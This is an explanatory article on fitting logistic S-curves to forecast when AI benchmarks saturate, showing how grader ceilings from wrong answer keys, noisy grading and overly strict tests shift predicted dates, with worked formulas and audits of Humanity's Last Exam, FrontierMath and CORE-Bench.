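# Grader ceilings in S-curve forecasts of when AI benchmarks will be completed

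## How an S-curve is used to predict when a benchmark will be completed

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice chemistry questions, software bugs to repair or competition mathematics problems. An AI system attempts all of them, and its score is usually the share it gets right, from 0 to 100%. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and follow progress. Forecasters also ask when the best score on a benchmark will come close to the top of the scale, since that date may indicate when AI systems will have a practical skill. *AI in 2030*, a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, extrapolates several benchmarks in this way. The timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, has a step that depends on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering.

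Forecasters usually rely on a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a height called its ceiling. Many set the ceiling at 100%, but that score may be unreachable. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that even the best hypothetical model might never score 100% on a test set with mislabelled examples. A grader ceiling is a ceiling that falls below 100% because of how answers are marked, not because of what the AI system can do. Its height directly affects the predicted date.

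### Why scores follow an S-curve

A straight line through rising scores must at some date pass 100%, which no score can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple reason for preferring an S. Suppose that each AI model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on one numerical scale. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores near 0, and a model far above it scores near 100%. In between, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability. Smoothing the two corners gives

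score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The slope α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, because a small gain in capability then lets a model solve most of them. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although the equation contains no dates, the estimated capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year. Substituting this linear trend into σ gives a logistic curve in time, with a growth rate of 0.55α per year.

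The assumption of a straight line is the weaker part of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best-performing description was a separate trend for reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering), two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. A logistic curve has a single growth rate, so a curve fitted mostly to scores from before such a speed-up will tend to give a date that is too late, whatever its ceiling.

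### The formula and the saturation date

With a ceiling that can take any value, the curve is

S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

Here S(t) is the best score at date t and L is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the date at which the score reaches half of L, and the growth rate k, measured per year, sets how steep the curve is. The score rises fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of kL/4 per year. With k = 1 and L = 100%, that is 25 percentage points a year.

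Some benchmarks also have a floor. Random guessing on questions with four options earns about 25%, so the curve should start there. Writing F for the floor, the formula becomes

S(t) = F + (L − F) / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))),

and the midpoint is now the date at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.

To get a date out of the curve, the forecaster chooses a saturation threshold q, the score that will count as completing the benchmark, and solves S(t) = q. Without a floor, this means 1 + exp(−k(t − m)) = L/q, and therefore exp(−k(t − m)) = (L − q)/q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the saturation date:

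t = m + (1/k) ln(q / (L − q)).

With a floor, the fraction inside the logarithm is (q − F)/(L − q).

The fraction compares the score needed to meet the threshold with the distance between the threshold and the ceiling. As q approaches L, that distance shrinks towards zero and the predicted date gets later without limit. If q equals or exceeds L, there is no date, because the curve never reaches q. For a benchmark with a ceiling of 92%, no floor and a growth rate of 1 per year, the formula gives the following.

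| Saturation threshold | Distance below the ceiling | Years after the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 points | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2 points | 3.8 |
| 91% | 1 point | 4.5 |
| 91.9% | 0.1 points | 6.8 |
| 92% or more | none | no date |

Close to the ceiling, each tenfold reduction in the remaining distance costs about another 2.3 years.

### One fit from start to finish

The method grew out of attempts to predict a model's scores from the amount of computation used to train it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, trace it through Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3 in 2020 to David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Owen could predict aggregate performance this way, but not performance on individual tasks.

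Pimpale and colleagues made their own forecast in February 2025. One of its targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had checked by hand. The first step in fitting a curve is to collect scores, and forecasters must choose which ones to use, because an AI model's result depends on the program that feeds it the task and gives it tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple program they wrote, and 62.2% with the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts, one using only their own runs of 17 models and the other adding the results on public leaderboards.

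The forecaster then orders the scores by release date and keeps only the running best, dropping every model that an earlier one had already beaten, because the question is when any system will reach the threshold. (Pimpale and colleagues keep ties; Epoch AI's default is to keep a model only if it scored strictly higher than all its predecessors.) This step leaves few points. When Krakauer (2026) did the same for five well-known benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, between seven and ten points remained for each.

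The scores then need a common scale. Where guessing earns marks, the forecaster subtracts the guessing rate and divides by the distance from there to the maximum:

normalised score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate).

The maximum in this formula is an assumption about the ceiling. *AI in 2030* uses a perfect score. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis instead used lower maxima for some questions in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test whose makers supply such values. SWE-bench Verified needs no correction for guessing, because random code almost never fixes a bug.

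The ceiling can be fixed in advance or estimated from the data. Pimpale and colleagues fixed it at 100% for SWE-bench Verified. They fixed it at 1.67 for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 represents a human expert's result and higher scores are possible. That figure is the average of the scores the benchmark's makers thought achievable on each task. Krakauer estimated the ceiling along with the rest of the curve and got 94% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic but asymmetric, and its estimated ceiling was 104%, above the maximum possible score.

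Once L is set, the computer searches for the k and m that bring the curve closest to the points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps. Pimpale and colleagues instead fitted a straight line from release date to a model's Elo rating, a measure based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then a logistic curve from Elo rating to benchmark score. Together, the two still make a logistic curve in time. When they tested this method on older data, predicting leading models' scores on six benchmarks, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 when predicting directly from the date. Some of those tests looked only two months ahead, so they give little idea of how well the method predicts scores years ahead.

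The last step is to find the date when the curve reaches a chosen threshold. Pimpale and colleagues chose 90%, which they call an arbitrary marker of strong performance. With the public leaderboard results included, the curve reached 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With their own simple program, it reached 90% in January 2028. The intervals come from refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, and they extend further towards late dates than early ones. One reason is that the formula for the date divides by k, the curve's steepness, so a small decrease in k delays the date by more than an equal increase brings it forward.

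The predicted completion date also depends on the threshold. The slower forecast was a score of 54% in January 2026 and 90% two years later, which implies a k of about 1 per year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. At that rate, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would add about nine months, and raising it again to 99% would add another nineteen.

### Three meanings of "saturated"

Forecasters and benchmark designers do not always mean the same thing when they call a benchmark saturated. In the simplest usage, a benchmark is saturated once the best score passes a chosen threshold, which Krakauer sets at 90%. This rule is easy to apply and to check afterwards, but it does not depend on where the ceiling is. Krakauer estimates a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, so his threshold is two points below the plateau, on a part of the curve that is almost flat.

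Another usage ties saturation to a fixed share of the ceiling, such as 90% of L. If p is that share, then q = pL, and the formula for the date becomes

t = m + (1/k) ln(p / (1 − p)).

When completion is defined as a share of the ceiling, the ceiling cancels out of the formula for the date, so a date exists for any share below 100%. Studies of how technologies spread usually define it this way, and a common measure is the time a curve takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, a 2026 note on such rules, Levinson shows that several rules that look geometric are equivalent to choosing a share of the ceiling. For example, drawing a tangent at the midpoint and marking where it meets the ceiling is the same as choosing 88.08%. Levinson advises stating the convention, so that readers do not mistake a difference in convention for a disagreement about the process. On a benchmark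 with a ceiling of 92%, 90% of the ceiling is a score of 82.8%, so a forecaster who uses that threshold will predict saturation well before one who uses a score of 90%.

In the remaining usage, a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish among the top-performing models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation this way in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, with two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as far as it can be inferred from results. For each of 60 text-based benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which it might vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large.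 Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the sample. Take a benchmark with 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. Counting it as 20 questions gives a standard error of about 9 points and an index of 0.95, while counting all 400 gives 2 points and an index of 0.38, which is only moderate. When the study switched to the full number of questions as a check, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bins. The ranking therefore depends less on this choice than the count of 29 does. The choice also affects the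 finding that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated, because the formula itself gives a lower index when the number of questions is larger.

More importantly for forecasting, the index contains no independent estimate of the ceiling. It uses the best score so far instead, so five models bunched together at 30% would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for cases where the top models are statistically alike but not near the ceiling, and where a new kind of model may spread their scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example in their slides presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

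Such recoveries are common enough that a flat stretch in the running best is weak evidence of a ceiling. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in language processing and computer vision by shape. In 378, the record rose early and then stalled, while 241 looked more like a long stall followed by a sudden jump. A stall can also mean that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of evaluation noise and benchmark ceilings are rarely available.

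## Why a perfect answerer can score below 100%: wrong keys, noisy grading and strict tests

A benchmark's grader ceiling is the score an AI system would get if it answered every question correctly. Nobody has such a system, but people can estimate the ceiling by rechecking questions, official answers and rejected responses by hand. Several groups have done this for well-known benchmarks, and some of their estimates are far lower than the benchmarks' makers had assumed.

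### Three sources of lost marks

An answer-key error is a wrong or ambiguous official answer that leads graders to mark a correct response wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe one from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was less than 1, on the grounds that chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The correct answer for the algorithm itself is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly got no mark.

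Grading can also be noisy, meaning that the same response may pass once and fail the next time because human graders disagree, an AI judge is inconsistent, or a software test fails at random. The highest score expected under such grading is called the noise ceiling. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, an AI model compares each response with the official answer, and the operators warn that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in edge cases, such as how precise an answer must be. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, updated its graders in August and attributed the resulting slight rise in scores to more robust grading.

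A strict grader is a test or rubric that rejects some correct work even though the official answer is right and the same work always gets the same verdict. Usually it checks for something that wasn't required in the task. For example, some SWE-bench tests accept a repair only if it uses a function name that isn't given in the task.

Two checks can distinguish wrong keys, noisy grading and strict tests. The first is to grade the same correct response again. If the verdict changes, the grading is noisy. If it doesn't, the second check is to grade a correct response that uses another form or method. A pass suggests that the grader is too strict. If no correct response ever passes, the key is wrong.

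### The misgrading equation

Let p be the share of questions that a model truly answers correctly. Suppose that graders reject a correct answer with probability b and accept a wrong one with probability a. Correct answers then contribute (1 − b)p to the score and wrong ones contribute a(1 − p), so the observed score is

S = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

A perfect answerer has p = 1 and scores 1 − b, which is the ceiling (L in the logistic formula). A model that gets everything wrong scores a, which is the floor (F). Where guessing earns marks, p counts only the questions a model can really solve, and a includes its lucky guesses. With b = 8% and a = 2%, a model that solves half the questions scores 47% and a perfect one scores 92%.

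Solving for p gives (S − a)/(1 − a − b), the normalised score used in curve fitting, where 1 − b is the maximum value of S. Epoch AI rescales scores this way, using error rates where it knows them, before combining 59 benchmarks into an index of AI capability.

The equation assumes that errors have nothing to do with how hard a question is or which model answers it. If question i has its own values aᵢ, bᵢ and pᵢ, averaging over all the questions gives

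S = a + (1 − a − b)p − cov(aᵢ + bᵢ, pᵢ),

where a, b and p are now averages. The last term is a covariance, which is positive when the questions with marking errors are also the ones a model finds easy. In that case the model scores less than the simple equation predicts. When the errors sit in the hardest questions, it scores more, and weak models lose almost nothing. For a perfect answerer every pᵢ is 1 and the covariance vanishes, so the ceiling is 1 − b either way. What changes is the path by which scores approach it, and forecasters fit their curves to that path.

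Errors can also depend on which model is being graded. If an AI judge favours answers worded like its own, b differs between models and the benchmark has no single ceiling.

### Cases that strain the definitions

If the key to a four-option multiple-choice question says B but the right answer is C, a perfect answerer never gets the mark. A model that picks at random among the three wrong options gets it a third of the time, and one that shares the question-writer's misconception gets it every time. For this question, b is 1 and a is at least 1/3, so the slope 1 − a − b is negative and scores fall as models improve.

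If the key is wrong on 6% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect answerer scores 94%. A weaker model that gets 98% of the sound questions right, and gives the key's wrong answer on half of the others, scores 95.1%. The perfect answerer's score, 1 − b, is therefore a soft ceiling, meaning that a model can exceed it by matching the key's mistakes.

If a question has two defensible answers but the key lists only one, a perfect answerer with no reason to prefer either loses half a mark on average. Models lose nothing if they all happen to read the question as its writer did. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report two such questions among 50 unpublished research calculations they collected from theoretical physicists. The prompts left some conventions open, which an automated analysis revealed only after the final runs. The team then widened the key to cover the conventions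 that the tested models had used, but a later model that picks another valid convention could still lose the mark.

A mistake in a question can make the official answer wrong for the question the models saw, which counts as an answer-key error under the definition above. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mathematics problem whose printed statement differed from the intended one, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed. Correcting a question takes more work than correcting a key or a grader, because the evaluator has to run the models again instead of re-marking their old responses. In January 2026 Epoch AI re-marked old responses to one Tier 4 problem that had a faulty grader, and reran another, which had a faulty statement, on every model that had scored over 10%.

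Disagreement over a rubric can be either noise or ambiguity. Suppose that each grader independently accepts a correct essay 90% of the time. One grader gives a noise ceiling of 90%, while a majority vote of three raises it to 97.2%. But if one grader in ten believes that a good essay must cite a source, more grading only gives a more precise estimate of that split. Neither p nor the ceiling has a definite value until someone decides what counts as correct. Zhai and colleagues had this problem with HLE, where they listed 689 of the 2,500 questions as uncertain because their experts could not establish whether the questions were valid.

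### Shortfalls with other causes

Chance raises some scores and lowers others, so it doesn't change the average over many runs or lower the ceiling. On a benchmark of n questions, a model with expected score s has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). At an expected score of 90%, that is 2.1 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 1.3 points on the 500 of SWE-bench Verified.

The running best, however, keeps only the highest scores. If five equally good models each have an expected score of 90% on GPQA Diamond, the best of the five will average up to about 92.5%, so a record can be a couple of points above the true ceiling. The real overshoot is usually smaller, because this estimate treats all questions as equally uncertain. A question with a wrong key tends to get the same mark on every run, which adds no scatter.

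Open-ended tasks have a different kind of limit, set by the task rather than by grading. When the score measures how fast a program runs, for example, better grading would not change the best achievable result. Pimpale and colleagues used a maximum of 1.67 for RE-Bench, which is an estimate of such a limit.

A model can also score below 100% on a sound benchmark because it is unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the measure required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts. Better models could recover the marks lost to unreliability, but not those lost to a wrong key.

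### Faulty questions and lost marks

Early audits looked at benchmarks that models had nearly completed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU questions by hand and produced a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained errors, but the rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined were faulty.

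In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, including MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They discarded two of the 270 MMLU mathematics questions and 352 of 600 questions about images.

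However, the share of faulty questions is not the same as b. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions was larger than the share the models got wrong. The models must have earned marks on some faulty questions, presumably by interpreting unclear questions as their writers intended. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% can therefore put the ceiling too low.

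Their search method has the opposite bias, because it misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. They therefore call their counts a lower bound.

Cleaning the questions also showed that models lost some of the last few points through real mistakes, although faulty questions accounted for more than half of their apparent failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks. For example, most models failed a question that asked whether the coffee or the pen got full of ink when someone stirred the coffee with the pen. A forecaster who had set the ceiling at the models' current score would have counted such mistakes as marking errors.

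### Humanity's Last Exam: how a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

HLE's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted questions that leading models could not answer. Contributors submitted over 70,000, and only the 13,000 or so that several models failed went on to human review. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the submissions, or 2,800 questions, had wrong keys and models almost never matched those keys, nearly all of them would pass the filter and make up more than a fifth of the 13,000.

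Expert reviewers had to catch errors in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the biology and chemistry answers using AI analysis and human review. It judged about 29% of them to be wrong or misleading in light of published research. HLE's makers ran their own check and arrived at 18%.

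Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts decided the disputed cases. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which do not affect scores, so 1,143 out of 2,500 is not the benchmark's error rate.

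The scores allow a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed, and roughly 8 to 11 points over the full set of text questions. Since the whole gain comes from the changed questions, dividing the gain over the full set by the gain on the changed questions gives their share of the set. For most of the models, this estimate is about 26%.

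The misgrading equation assumes that grading errors are unrelated to difficulty. If that holds and a is close to zero, every model should lose the same fraction b of the marks it has earned, but in these results the fractions differ by a factor of two.

| Model | Score on original HLE | Score after repairs | Share of earned marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 17% |
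| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 32% |

The weaker models lost more because they found the faulty questions easier than the rest. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 solved 43% of the changed questions and about 24% of the others, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 49% and 48%. The difficulty filter would produce this pattern, since an easy question could pass it only if its key was wrong. Another possible reason is that the repairers consulted AI models' answers, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

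If 26% of the questions had faults that affect scoring and the uncertain questions are sound, a perfect answerer would score at least 74% on the original set. It might score a little higher, because the models earned 8% to 20% of the marks on the faulty questions before the repairs, and the stronger models tended to earn more. If it earned 20% of those marks, it would score about 79%.

Scores have now reached this range. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5 at 53% in June. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. That score also rules out the possibility that graders reject correct answers to all of the uncertain questions, which would put the ceiling near 50%.

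The makers have responded with cleaner sets. Scale Labs says the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a set to move to when models reach the original's noise ceiling. "Noise ceiling" is a loose term here, because most of the faults that Zhai and colleagues found in the answers were plain wrong answers. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses it in its current index and lists the original as a legacy test (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In October 2026 the firm measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*).

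That 68% cannot simply be added to a series of scores from the original HLE, because the questions have changed. The corrections raise scores, but the makers of HLE-Rolling also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which lowers scores.

### FrontierMath: when wrong keys look like a limit of the models

FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, divided into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) explains that by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

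Human review brought the figure to 42%. The second version, released in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI now treats 43% of the old Tiers 1–3 and 40% of the old Tier 4 as faulty, which implies ceilings of 57% and 60%. The assumed ceiling for Tiers 1–3 fell from 90% to 57% within eight months.

Forecasters had assumed a higher ceiling. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, and its page listed a probable error rate of 10% as one factor. The question resolved No. With a ceiling of 57%, even a perfect mathematician could not have reached 85% on the uncorrected problems.

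The low ceiling also hid how good the models already were. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions were available to OpenAI, the benchmark's funder, and 42% of the rest. Its overall score of about 50% was 88% of the 57% ceiling, though it looks like the halfway point. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

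Tier 4 scores allow a rough check on this kind of rescaling. Tech Jack Solutions lists 40% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old version, which rescales to 67%. The Decoder gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 on the new version. With only 41 private problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so 67% and 75% are compatible, though the model settings differ and the source of the 40% is unclear.

Before the correction, the faults looked like a limit of the models. In its October 2025 article, Epoch AI reported on 32 attempts by GPT-5 at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% on one attempt and 46% at least once in 32, and each doubling of attempts added less than the last. All the models together solved 165 problems, or 57%, across all their runs. Another hundred attempts at ten of the unsolved problems produced no correct answers. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited attempts would solve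 less than 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about a fifth of the problems were probably out of reach for current models.

The pooled runs left 125 problems unsolved, and a 43% error rate on 290 problems also gives about 125. The two groups may not match exactly, since a model can sometimes match a faulty key, but marking errors probably account for most of what looked like a limit of capability. Someone had to check the problems to find this out, because more attempts could not have distinguished a problem the model cannot solve from one with a wrong key.

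### Faults that only strong models expose

CORE-Bench asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' own code and data. In December 2025 its makers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that manual regrading had raised one agent's score from 78% to 95%. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected the agent's answers in eight tasks, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini had alerted the makers to the problem. They removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

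Some of the rejections came from how the makers set the tolerance for numerical answers. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. By the usual formula for three runs, that interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the average. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had zero width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Even when it works as intended, a 95% interval excludes about one correct result in twenty, which puts the ceiling slightly below 100%. Other rejections came from vague tasks, where the agent chose a valid interpretation or method that the makers did not foresee.

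The makers had checked every paper by hand when they built the benchmark, but these faults were hard to see because the best agent then scored only about 20%. In the misgrading equation, false rejections lower a model's score by bp. With b at 17%, an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks loses about 3 points, and one that solves 95% loses about 16. Scores from a benchmark's early years therefore contain little information about its ceiling.

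Regrading accounts for only part of the progress on CORE-Bench. Before any regrading, the same model scored 42% with the benchmark makers' standard program for running agents and 78% with Claude Code. The best score with the standard program was 51%, from an earlier model. If scores had levelled off there, the cause would have been the program rather than the grader.

Chandra and colleagues had a similar experience with their physics problems. At first they thought that their best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had made mistakes on several problems. After consulting the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found that the official solutions were wrong and Astra's answers were right in every case. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so three uncorrected answer keys would have limited a perfect answerer to 94%.

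The one problem no model solved asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its official solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers also have to work with imprecise data. The models' failure could reflect a real gap in ability or an overly strict answer key.

Both teams found the errors by looking at answers that graders had rejected. This check lowers *b* but can leave *a* unchanged, because nobody has a reason to re-examine a wrong answer that matches a wrong key.

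## How a wrong ceiling moves the predicted date

Suppose grading errors hold a benchmark's ceiling at 90%, but a forecaster sets the curve's ceiling at 100%. If the curve is fitted to low scores, it gives nearly the right date for the middle of the climb but predicts high scores too early. Fitting it to scores near the real ceiling makes the curve flatten out, so the forecaster wrongly concludes that progress is slowing.

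Both effects follow from the logistic formula. In the derivations below, scores are fractions, with full marks equal to 1, and the floor is assumed to be zero. L is the true ceiling and A is the ceiling the forecaster assumes.

### Fitting to low scores

Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))) is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

S(t) ≈ L exp(−km) · exp(kt).

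This is plain exponential growth. Low scores determine the growth rate k and the product L exp(−km), but they say almost nothing about L and m separately. A forecaster who assumes too high a ceiling can fit the same scores equally well by moving the midpoint later. The two products match when

m′ = m + (1/k) ln(A/L),

where m′ is the midpoint of the forecaster's curve.

If the true ceiling is 0.90, the growth rate is 2 per year and the midpoint is at year 0, a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 1 puts the midpoint at 0.053 years, or 19 days late. The two curves give these dates, in years.

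| Score | True date | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 3 weeks early |
| 80% | 1.04 | 0.75 | 3.5 months early |
| 85% | 1.42 | 0.92 | 6 months early |
| 89% | 2.24 | 1.10 | 14 months early |
| 95% | never | 1.52 | no true date |

Subtracting the predicted date from the true one gives the error for any threshold q:

error = (1/k) ln[(1 − q/A) / (1 − q/L)].

The numerator is the share of the climb that the forecaster thinks will remain when the score reaches q, and the denominator is the share that actually will. At a score of 85%, the forecaster expects 15% of the climb to remain, but only 5.6% does. Since the formula divides by k, the same mistake moves the predicted date further on a benchmark where scores rise slowly. At a growth rate of 1 per year, a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will predict a date that is too early by this many months.

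| True ceiling | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 92% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| 85% | 2.3 | 14.7 | no true date |

A forecast of when scores will reach 50% hardly depends on the ceiling. But in a forecast of when they will reach 90%, the error in the predicted date is more than twice as large when the true ceiling is 92% as when it is 95%.

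Early scores give the forecaster little warning that the ceiling is wrong. In the worked example, the forecaster's curve is at 10.1% when the true score is 10%, and at 31.0% when it is 30%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of a score of 30% is about 2 points, so the difference can't be detected from one such score. The gap grows to 3 points at a true score of 50% and to 9 points at 85%, but by then the forecast has already failed.

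The usual error bars don't account for a wrong ceiling either. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, resampled the SWE-bench Verified scores but kept the ceiling at 100% every time.

### Fitting to scores near the ceiling

The error is different at higher scores, and is easiest to see on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a score S are ln(S/(1 − S)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 2.9 at 95%. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of a logistic curve rise in a straight line with slope k, so a forecaster who assumes that ceiling is in effect drawing such a line.

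With a true ceiling of L, the score rises at a rate of kS(L − S)/L. Dividing this by S(1 − S) converts it into a rate of change in log-odds:

apparent growth rate = k(L − S) / (L(1 − S)).

The apparent rate is close to the true rate k at low scores, but falls to zero as the score S approaches the ceiling L, even though the underlying progress has not changed. With a ceiling of 90%, the apparent rate is 89% of the true rate at a score of 50%, 56% at a score of 80% and 37% at a score of 85%.

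Suppose the forecaster in the worked example extends the latest log-odds trend after each new record. The predicted date for 95%, a score no system will ever reach, then keeps getting later.

| Best score so far | Date | Apparent growth rate per year | Predicted date for 95% | Predicted wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 1.42 | 0.74 | 3.05 | 1.6 |
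| 88% | 1.89 | 0.37 | 4.46 | 2.6 |

Forecasts for thresholds just below the ceiling are little better. When the score is 80%, this forecaster expects reaching 89% to take another 0.63 years, but it takes 1.20. The predictions are still too early because the apparent rate keeps falling after each forecast.

Most forecasters fit the whole series of records, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect. For example, six scores from the same true curve, spaced half a year apart, rise from 10.7% at year −1 to 85.7% at year 1.5. The least-squares logistic fit to these scores with a ceiling of 100% has a growth rate of about 1.6 instead of 2, and it reaches 95% at about year 2.0. The fitted curve is within about four percentage points of every score, with the largest gap at the most recent score, where the curve is too high.

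The old version of FrontierMath, with its ceiling of 57%, was a severe case. At a score of 50%, roughly what GPT-5.4 Pro achieved, the formula gives an apparent growth rate a quarter of the true one. Anyone watching the raw scores then could easily have concluded that AI progress in mathematics was stalling.

The same distortion can affect capability estimates that don't involve dates. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below 100%, but the curve in their main model runs from 0 to 100%. On a benchmark with a 90% ceiling, an AI model that truly solves 95% of the questions scores 85.5%. Their equation would then place the AI model 1.8/α above the benchmark's difficulty, when the correct distance is 2.9/α. Scores on other benchmarks may offset the error if they are not close to those benchmarks' ceilings.

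### A ceiling set too low

A forecaster who knows about marking errors may overcorrect and set A below L. The error formula still applies, but its sign changes, so the predicted dates are too late. If q is at or above A, the forecaster predicts that models will never reach that score.

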